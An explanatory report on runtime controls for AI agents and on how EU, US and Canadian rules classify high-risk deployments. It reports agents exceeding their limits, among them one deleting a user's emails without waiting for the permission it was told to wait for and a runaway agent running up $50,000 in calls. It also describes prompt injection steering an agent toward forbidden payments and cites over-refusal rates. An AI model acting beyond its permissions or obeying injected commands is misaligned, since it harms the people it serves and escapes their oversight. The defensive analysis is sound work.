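# Which AI agent deployments need the strongest runtime controls

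## What are runtime controls, and how do they differ from instructions and audits?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a payment service or an email account, as well as through text. Businesses and public bodies now use agents to pay bills, screen job applicants, handle benefit claims and renew prescriptions. A runtime control is a safeguard that works while the agent is running. Before release, training shapes how the model tends to behave, and tests check a sample of that behaviour. An audit examines the records after the agent has run.

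Safeguards have to work during the run because nobody can write down in advance what an agent will do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, with a language model deciding along the way which actions to take, in what order, and how many. Unlike a payroll script, which takes the same steps every month, an agent may take different steps when given the same task twice. A run can have anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. There is no sharp line between agents and other software. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats the difference as a matter of degree that depends on how complex the goal and the surroundings are, how well the system adapts, and how little supervision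 it needs.

An assessment must look at a deployment, meaning a particular agent in a particular setting, with its tools, permissions, users and affected people. The provider is the body that develops or markets the system, and the deployer is the body that uses it under its own authority. One deployer may use a model to summarise invoices, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, while another may use the same model to pay them, where a mistake can lose the money.

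### One payment, step by step

A tool call is a single request by an agent to act on or read from another system. The model produces structured text with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, and other software decides what to do with that text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour.

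Suppose an agent in an accounts department has to deal with an emailed invoice for €3,200.

1. The deployer's application sends the model the task, the email and a list of available tools: look up a supplier, read a purchase order, send a payment.
2. The model requests the purchase order. The application fetches it and passes it back.
3. The model requests a payment, giving the supplier, the account number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The request is a few lines of text inside the deployer's own software.
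4. A checkpoint compares the request with the deployer's rules.
5. If the request passes, the application instructs the bank, and the bank pays.
6. The confirmation goes back to the model, which works out the next step.

Step 4 is the natural place for a control. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) puts the checkpoint there because software can still inspect the action before it has any outside effect. Such checkpoints are now ordinary commercial products. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced one on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. It sits between the agent and its tools. Once a deployer attaches a set of rules, it blocks every call that no rule allows.

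Controls can act at other points too. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the same product can remove a tool from the list at step 1 if the rules would always deny it, which keeps the tool hidden from the model. The bank can apply its own limits at step 5. A control can also run in the operating system, beneath the tool calls, and for some agents it probably has to. If an agent can write and run its own scripts, a checkpoint on tool calls may check only the request to run a script, not what the script does. *ActPlane* (2026) describes an operating-system control built for this gap. On the paper's own benchmark, the control resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives tested, which included filters on prompts and on tool calls, and it slowed agent workloads by 1.9%.

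### The range of controls

From weakest to strongest, the main options look like this for the invoice.

| Control | What happens when the agent requests the payment |
|---|---|
| Log only | The payment goes out, and the software records it. |
| Alert | The payment goes out, and a member of staff receives a warning. |
| Cap or narrower permissions | The payment goes out only if it is below a set amount, or only to suppliers on a list. |
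| Delay | The payment waits for a fixed time, and a person can cancel it before then. |
| Approval gate | The payment waits until an authorised person approves it. |
| Block | The payment does not go out. The agent receives a refusal and may carry on with other work. |
| Suspend the agent | The payment does not go out, and the agent can make no more tool calls until a person restarts it. |

The order is rough. A delayed payment still goes through if nobody checks it during the delay, and a €100 cap restrains an agent more than an approval gate whose reviewer approves everything. Systems also divide the range differently. Kaptein and colleagues use three outcomes, pass, steer and block, where steering includes pausing for a person's approval or adding a compliance hint to what the model reads. One setting in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* is the simplest form of approval gate, which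 pauses the program until someone approves the call.

A blocked call does not have to end the task. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that checks every proposed call and returns each denial to the agent, so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative without involving the user. This seems to work reasonably well. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a similar check, found that telling the agent which rule it had broken, rather than only refusing the call, raised task success for four of five models.

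Everything in the table from the cap downwards counts as an enforced control, provided that software outside the model carries it out and the agent cannot skip it. Logs and alerts do not count, because they do not restrain the agent. The condition also excludes the checking steps that many agents are supposed to call themselves. Kaptein and colleagues class these as voluntary compliance, since an agent can leave them out. Under enforced compliance, every action must pass through the checker before it runs.

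The difference is clearest under prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent reads, such as the text of an invoice. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does not try to protect the model's reasoning from such commands. The attack may well make the agent request a forbidden action, but software that has not processed the invoice then blocks the request.

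### Why instructions, permissions and audits fall short

The simplest safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never pay more than €5,000 without approval". Instructions reduce violations but don't prevent them all. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this at AWS with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, using requests written to draw it into breaking a rule. Without the rules in its prompt, the agent carried out a call that broke a rule in more than 98% of these episodes. With the rules, it still did so in 13% to 15% of them, and it also turned down about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the requests were designed to cause violations, these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would break rules in ordinary use.

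An agent can also lose an instruction. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for permission. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The rule existed only as text that the model might not take into account, whereas an approval gate on the delete tool would have blocked the deletions until Yue approved them, even after the instruction was lost.

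*LEANGUARD* compares agents with and without the checkpoint on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Without it, agents executed at least 33 calls that the written policy forbade. With it, they executed none, and when they also received feedback on denials, their task success was not significantly different from that of agents without the checkpoint. The zero follows by construction, since the checkpoint blocks whatever the policy forbids. The more informative result comes from a separate test of prompt injection, where the success rate of attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks presumably used calls that the policy allowed, which the checkpoint does not block.

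A runtime control is also only as reliable as the software or model that applies its rules. Software can enforce a €5,000 limit without judgement, because it only has to compare two numbers. If a policy exists only in prose, the deployer may have to use a second language model as the guard, and that model can make mistakes too. The best guard that Shang and colleagues trained let through about 8% of the rule-breaking episodes and blocked about 6% to 7% of the legitimate ones.

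Ordinary access control, the familiar system of roles and permissions, does enforce. If the agent has no permission to send payments, it sends none. The trouble is what the check leaves out. Kaptein and colleagues write a general policy as a function

$$\pi(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ the steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ the action it now proposes, and $\Sigma$ a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. Access control typically uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. (An instruction in the prompt does not fit the formula at all, because it evaluates nothing.)

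In the invoice example, the agent is allowed to edit supplier records and send payments, and it needs both permissions to do its job. If it changed the supplier's account number ten minutes ago, following instructions in an email, the payment it now requests would go to a thief. The permission check would still return 0, as usual. The example in Kaptein and colleagues is a database read followed by an email to an outsider. Each step is innocent by itself, but together they may be a data leak.

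Many systems check permissions only once, at start-up. Six national cyber agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warn about this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions, and approves payments without setting off an alert. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews newer checks that could address these weaknesses by keeping a history and testing relations between calls, such as the order of events or where a value came from. Deployers who have only ordinary checks can't assume that these cover sequences of calls.

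In the agencies' scenario, the records look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's name, and this delays detection. Audits often have this problem, and they also come after the money has gone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Designing for Doubt* that a model can correct a wrong sentence by writing another, but it cannot take back a payment that way. Agents are also fast. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. A spending cap would have stopped the agent early on, whereas a dashboard could only have displayed the total. Reviews can also be very slow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI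 discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical, yet did not discover or disclose them until months later.

Audits are still useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blocking, which prevents harm as it is about to happen, from auditing, which establishes afterwards what happened and who was responsible. An audit depends on what the software recorded. If the log has no field for approvals, investigators can't tell from that log whether anyone approved a payment. Shavit and colleagues (2023) proposed a sensible rule of thumb that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

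### Objectives, controls, guardrails and evidence

Much confusion in this area comes from using one word, usually "governance" or "guardrails", for things that serve different purposes. Koch distinguishes four of them, and the accounts department can illustrate each.

- A *governance objective* is a goal, often from a law, a standard or a company's own policy: the firm pays only what it owes.
- A *technical control* is any mechanism that serves the goal, for instance bank credentials that work for one account only.
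- A *runtime guardrail* is a technical control that intervenes during execution. It allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action, as an approval gate on large payments does.
- *Assurance evidence* shows what controls exist, whether they ran, and with what effect. A signed record of each approval would qualify.

The distinction helps in assessing what organisations claim. A deployer may have an excellent policy document, which sets an objective, and complete logs, which provide some evidence, but still have nothing that can block the model's request before it reaches the bank. Koch similarly argues that an organisation can satisfy a formal governance framework while its agent runs without meaningful runtime controls. Koch's guardrails are largely the same as enforced controls, except that an enforced control must also sit where the agent cannot skip it.

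### What strong controls cost

Whether a deployer can put an enforced control on every tool call depends partly on the time and money it takes. The checks themselves can add little computing time. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record. Using a second model as a monitor is more expensive, and Shavit and colleagues estimated that it could double the cost of running the system.

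The larger drawback of runtime controls is that they can reduce the useful work agents do. In a preliminary evaluation over 144 scenarios, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that runtime enforcement blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorised tasks was between 75% and 92%. Tuning could improve one only by worsening the other. Kaptein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a checker that blocks everything prevents all violations but lets no work get done. They propose that each organisation set a limit on the violations it will tolerate and get as much work as possible out of its agents within that limit. A large fleet of agents also generates more approval requests than staff can read properly, and Koch expects people to bypass controls that make a system unusable.

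Someone therefore has to decide where strong controls are worth their drawbacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following that advice would make the decision easy, but some deployers already let agents pay bills or renew prescriptions. They need to decide which deployments have enough harm potential that software should limit, hold or block the agent's actions, even if this makes its work slower and less useful. Harm potential means how badly, widely and lastingly a deployment could hurt people, and how likely that is.

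## Which sectors do laws and developers' policies single out, and on what grounds?

Most laws and developers' policies that call for extra care with some uses of AI name sectors, such as credit or health care. Many also limit their rules to consequential decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as refusing a loan, a job or a visa. These laws and policies agree fairly well about sectors, but they were written mostly for software that scores or ranks people, and they leave out much of what agents do.

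### The lists compared

The most detailed list is in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A high-risk system is one that the Act places under strict duties because of its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states or promotes for it. Annex III of the Act names eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
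4. employment and the management of workers
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Most AI in these areas is not high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the specific use cases listed under each heading count.

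Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, singles out decisions by their effect on people, not by sector. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every result.

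In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which applies to US federal agencies. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or employment, health, and critical infrastructure. This definition suits agents better than most of the others because it covers actions as well as decisions.

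Colorado and California have rules that apply to private companies. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in 2024, covers AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision. In August 2025 the legislature failed to agree on amendments and postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, so the 2024 wording is a better guide to which decisions worried lawmakers than to what companies must do today. California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a "significant decision". The final rules dropped insurance, which earlier drafts had included, and gave businesses that already use such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

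The developers' lists look similar to those in the laws, although they are contract terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 sets requirements for high-risk uses only where consumers receive the output. A qualified professional must review the output, and the deployer must disclose that AI was involved. Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 forbids making automated decisions that damage individual rights in high-risk domains without human supervision, and gives examples of these domains.

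| List | Money | Health | Legal status | Employment | Education | Vulnerable people | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Credit scoring; life and health insurance | Public healthcare eligibility; emergency calls and triage (medical devices have a separate route) | Asylum, visas, residence; policing; courts | Yes | Yes | No entry of their own, but a ground for adding uses | Payments, investment, private housing |
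| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with a serious effect | Same | Same | Same | Same | Recitals say such decisions should not concern children | Decisions with real human involvement; actions that decide nothing about a person |
| US memo M-25-21 | Credit, insurance, high-value property | Yes | Civil rights and liberties; government services | Yes | Yes | No entry in the definition | Private companies |
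| Colorado, 2024 text | Financial and lending services, insurance | Yes | Legal and essential government services | Yes | Yes | Through duties on discrimination, including by age and disability | Immigration, policing, infrastructure |
| California rules | Lending, accounts, money transfer services | Yes | No | Yes, including pay | Yes | No entry in the definition | Insurance, public benefits |
| OpenAI | Financial activities, credit, insurance | Yes | Migration, law enforcement, legal matters, government services | Yes | Yes | Separate rules on minors | Actions that are not high-stakes decisions |
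| Anthropic | Investment advice, loans, insurance | Yes, including mental health | Legal guidance and decisions with legal implications | Yes | Testing, admissions, accreditation | Separate rules on minors | Payments; business-to-business uses |
| Google | Finance, insurance | Yes | Legal matters, social welfare | Yes | Not among the examples | Not among the examples | Migration, education |

Every list that names sectors includes money, health and employment, but the financial entries differ in what they cover. Nearly all concern whether a person can get something, such as a loan, an insurance policy or a bank account. California's rule includes transferring funds in its definition of financial services, but it covers decisions to provide or deny the service, not whether a particular transfer should go through. OpenAI's "financial activities" might cover a large payment, if a payment counts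 as a high-stakes decision.

The financial entries in the EU's Annex III leave out some systems that handle money. The credit entry protects natural persons, and the European Commission confirms that it doesn't cover systems that only assess companies. In an example from the draft guidelines, an accounting firm uses AI to detect money laundering. The system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading because the firm is meeting its own legal duty rather than acting for the police. The invoice agent from the previous section is also outside Annex III, however much money it can send.

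These lists rarely treat vulnerable people as a separate category. The AI Act bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have special rules for minors, but an agent that shops for a person with dementia would not be high-risk under Annex III for that reason alone. The lists also omit routine cleanup tasks that can destroy data. None of them would have singled out the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, because it made no consequential decision about anyone.

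### The grounds for choosing these sectors

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page justifies regulating such uses on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so someone turned down for a job or a public benefit may be unable to show that the decision was unfair. That is a good reason to worry about AI decisions in any sector, so it does not explain why lawmakers chose these ones.

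*Article 7* of the Act gives more exact grounds. It lets the Commission add a use case to Annex III only if the use case falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission assesses this risk by eleven criteria, beginning with the system's intended purpose. The reasons given for the original areas in the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) closely match these criteria, although the Act does not score the areas against them.

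Two of the criteria the Commission has to consider are how far the people affected depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot opt out, and how much weaker they are than the deployer because of their age, knowledge, status or circumstances. Public benefits and migration are the clearest cases, since a refugee, for example, can't take an asylum claim elsewhere. Police and courts can take away a person's liberty, employers control people's income, and schools have power over children. Credit is less clear-cut, since a borrower can try another bank, but according to the recitals a credit score can also affect access to housing, electricity and telephone services.

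The Commission must also consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and whether it would fall mainly on one group. Critical infrastructure is on the list because a single failure in the water or electricity supply could endanger a whole city, even though no one has made a decision about any individual. For biometrics, the Commission warns that inaccurate remote identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, can discriminate by age, ethnicity or disability. It also warns that feeling watched can discourage people from speaking and assembling freely. Other criteria cover how widely a system is used or likely to be used, and what data it processes. Sensitive data is given the most weight, which is relevant to both biometrics and health insurance.

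Past harm is another ground for singling out a sector, and documented allegations made to the authorities count too. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It had used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to check.

Under *Article 7*, the Commission should consider how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome, but it may never treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This makes sense for a wrongful arrest or a manipulated election, but the rule makes no exception for a harmful mistake that staff correct the next morning. A deployer choosing between a short delay and an approval gate needs a finer measure of reversibility, though lawmakers choosing sectors may not.

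The Commission also considers autonomy, meaning how independently a system acts and whether a person can override it, but only when revising the list. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class, because it does not change the system's purpose. An agent that refuses loans by itself therefore starts from the same classification as a scoring tool whose every result a loan officer reviews.

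Two criteria can count against adding a use case. One is the benefit of using the AI, including possible improvements in product safety. The other is whether EU law already prevents the harm or gives people effective redress other than a claim for damages. The second criterion may partly explain why payments are missing, since EU payment law makes banks refund many unauthorised payments. That refund rule probably does little for a company whose own agent, acting within its permissions, pays the wrong supplier.

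The Commission must review the list every year, and Parliament or the Council can veto an addition within three months. The Commission can add only use cases that fall within the eight existing areas. Agents that pay company invoices, for example, would be hard to fit into any of these areas, so adding them would probably require new legislation.

### How the EU classifies an agent

Suppose a software company sells banks an agent for personal loan applications. The agent collects an applicant's documents, estimates whether the applicant can repay, and drafts the bank's reply. The software company is the provider and each bank is a deployer. The provider has to classify the agent before putting it on the market.

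An AI system can qualify as high-risk by two routes. Under the first, product safety law, it qualifies if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. AI in a surgical robot is an example. A 2026 amendment excluded AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency from this route, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. The loan agent is not part of such a product, so its provider turns to the second route, Annex III.

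An agent matches if its intended purpose includes one of the listed use cases. The provider can't decide this through the wording of the manual alone, because the European Commission also looks at sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The loan agent matches because it evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons.

Many agents have no such specific purpose. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if the provider presents a general-purpose system as useful across a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

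Taken literally, paragraph 12 could make many general office agents high-risk. It also weakens the case for relying on usage policies, because a policy that permits lending decisions as long as a person reviews them does not exclude lending. If the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses and a bank adapts the agent to assess borrowers, the bank may take over the provider's duties because it has changed the agent's intended purpose. Deployers who give a general agent a new job could easily miss this.

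A system that matches a use case can still escape under Article 6(3) of the Act. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a decision, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
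- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that bear on a case.

The exemption is for systems that do not materially influence the decision, and the European Commission reads its conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents under fixed headings may qualify, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful". A specific recommendation on a case goes beyond preparing for the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

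A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The loan agent does this when it estimates whether an applicant can repay. Recording someone's age or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions from it.

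The provider might try to split the agent into separate modules for collecting documents, calculating a score and writing the letter. The collecting module would probably qualify for the exemption if it were a separate product. But under paragraph 75 of the draft, components count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so the exemption for a single module no longer helps. The Commission expressly applies this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component stays outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape the assessment of the case.

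This seems the right way to treat agents, given cases like the changed account number and the payment in the previous section. But paragraph 75 applies to the design before release and does not require any software to track the sequence of steps while the agent runs.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Market surveillance authorities can ask for this documentation, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The exemption still depends heavily on providers judging their own products honestly, at least until an authority investigates.

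The European Commission published the guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Paragraph 12 in particular could change after the consultation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that adoption was due by the end of the year, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

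### What classification requires, and from when

High-risk systems are allowed, but they carry duties, most of which fall on the provider. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and build the system to record events automatically. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Depending on the risk and the context, those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

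Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. According to an introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a reprint of the Act, deployers that are public authorities or that use AI for credit assessments or insurance pricing must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

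These duties do not require software to block particular actions in advance. A bank could log everything the loan agent does, train its staff and install a stop button, and the agent could still send a refusal before anyone looked at it. Article 22 of the GDPR might give the applicant a remedy, but normally only after the refusal. A stop button also works only if someone notices the problem in time, which is difficult with a fast agent.

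The Act comes closest to requiring an approval gate in its rules on remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. But the Act does not specify whether software must enforce the wait or staff can simply follow a procedure. The American rules also rely mainly on safeguards other than approval gates. M-25-21 calls for agencies to provide testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, with a fail-safe where practicable. California's rules focus on notice, access to information and, in many cases, a right to opt out.

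The EU's duties also will not apply for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment mentioned above, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk through product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
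| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 (unchanged) |

The lawmakers' main reasons were that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had still published only one standard, on quality management. The amendment mentions agentic AI only in a list of technology codes that determines which bodies may assess which systems, and it creates no separate duties for agents.

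If a provider lawfully launches a high-risk system before the new date, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council extend this relief to later copies of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell the loan agent to new banks in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it had launched the agent before the new date and had not significantly changed its design. Few agents are likely to stay unchanged for that long, so the effect of this relief will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model, or a new tool such as the ability to send payments, as a significant change in design.

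## How is the potential harm of one deployment assessed?

Agents in the same sector can differ greatly in what they can do to people. In student finance, one agent might remind applicants of a deadline while another rejects their applications. The European Commission applies the criteria in Article 7 to whole types of use, but a deployer has to judge one agent with its specific tools and permissions.

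### Expected harm

The usual starting point is expected harm. An assessor multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adds up the results for everyone the deployment affects:

$$E[H] = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\, s_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that person $i$ suffers outcome $k$, and $s_{ik}$ is how bad that would be. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 student grants a year and pays 1% of them late, costing each affected student 100 dollars in overdraft fees. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × 100, or 10,000 dollars a year.

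The probabilities have to cover the whole deployment. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a harmful mistake on each tool call has about a 63% chance of making at least one over 1,000 calls, if the mistakes are independent.

Suppose a second agent never pays late but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that wrongly refuses all 10,000 applicants, at a cost of 1,000 dollars each. Its expected harm is also 10,000 dollars a year. Applicants would complain about the late payments within weeks, and staff could correct them as the complaints came in. The mass refusal would probably not happen for years, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the second agent was safe, and the fault would then cost 10 million dollars at once. A daily cap on refusals would greatly reduce the harm from the second agent but not from the first.

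Averages also don't show who bears the harm. If an agent wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants, the error rate is 1%. But if all 100 are among the 500 applicants with disabilities, the rate for that group is 20%.

Reversibility could be included in the severity figure, but the assessor would then have to guess how many people will appeal, how long they will wait, and what they will lose in the meantime. For example, a student who wins an appeal in November may already have given up a university place. It seems better to record reversibility separately, because it also affects whether people can review an action afterwards or must approve it first, under the rule of thumb from Shavit and colleagues.

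Severity is hard to measure. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that keeps its face recognition model's accuracy gap between young Black women and older white men below 10%. That figure does not measure the distress or lost income of people the model repeatedly misidentifies.

Deployers rarely know any of these probabilities before launch, so in practice they replace them with questions about the agent that someone can answer.

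### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government has one of the more detailed methods. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. It must also publish the result and meet the requirements for the resulting level. The directive also covers systems that only support a decision, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. For example, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) assesses a tool that summarises medical and service records for the staff who decide disability claims.

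The assessment is a questionnaire. The current version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The examples below come from the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups; whether fraudsters might target the system |
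| System | 9 | 17 | Whether a non-automated alternative exists if the system fails |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether the process is hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision, such as benefits, licensing or immigration |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Whether the system decides alone; how reversible and lasting the effects are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information; how many sources the data come from |

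The scoring has four steps.

1. The department adds up its points for risk. The total is the raw impact score, $R$.
2. It adds up its points from 41 further questions about mitigation, worth up to 77. These cover consultation, data quality, audit trails, ways to appeal, and privacy.
3. If the mitigation score, $M$, is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. In whole points, that means 62 or more.
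4. It divides the result, called the current score, by 169 and reads off the level.

$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same deduction as one with no points. Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment, made with an older version of the tool, in which the deduction lowered the raw score from 54 to 46 and the system was rated Level II.

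The duties get stricter with each higher level. The point ranges in the table are calculated on the assumption that the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, and the duties are those in the directive as it stood in 2024.

| Level | Score | Points | Outside expert review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | None | The system | No special approval |
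| II, moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | At least one expert | The system | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | 86–127 | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

According to Osler, a Canadian law firm, the duties that depend on the level also include staff training, documentation, and contingency plans for when the system is unavailable. Duties at every level include testing, monitoring, legal consultation, and a way for people to challenge decisions.

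For agents, the step from Level II to Level III matters most, because at Level III and above a person has to make the final decision. A department could meet that duty with an office procedure, but an approval gate would be much safer for a fast agent. The mitigation deduction can remove the duty, because a system with a raw score from 86 to 100 drops back to Level II if the department has enough mitigation points. The department can earn many of those points by consulting widely and protecting privacy, which are worthwhile but don't stop an agent from sending a wrongful refusal.

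### A student grant agent, before and after

Suppose an agent checks whether grant applications are complete and drafts letters for an officer, who decides each case. After a successful year, the department gives the agent a tool that lets it refuse applications without the officer. The points below are invented, but the questions are real and the totals stay within the official maximum for each area.

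| Question | Drafts letters | Can refuse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of automation | Partial (2) | Full (4) | +2 |
| Judgement or discretion needed | No (0) | Yes (4) | +4 |
| Reversibility | Reversible (1) | Difficult to reverse (3) | +2 |
| Duration of effects | Brief (1) | Years (3) | +2 |
| Effect on rights and freedoms | Little (1) | Moderate (2) | +1 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Little (1) | Moderate (2) | +1 |
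| Effect on health and well-being | Little (1) | Moderate (2) | +1 |
| Effect on economic interests | Little (1) | High (3) | +2 |
| Effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone | Little (1) | High (3) | +2 |
| All other answers | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| **Raw score** | **67 (40%)** | **84 (50%)** | **+17** |

Nine answers change when the agent goes from drafting letters to being able to refuse a student with no officer involved, but it stays at Level II. Its level could also change while its power to refuse students stayed the same. Two more points in any area, for example because the data now come from several sources, would take it to Level III, and the department would then need a person to make each final decision. If the department also had 62 mitigation points, the score would fall from 86 to 73 and the agent would return to Level II.

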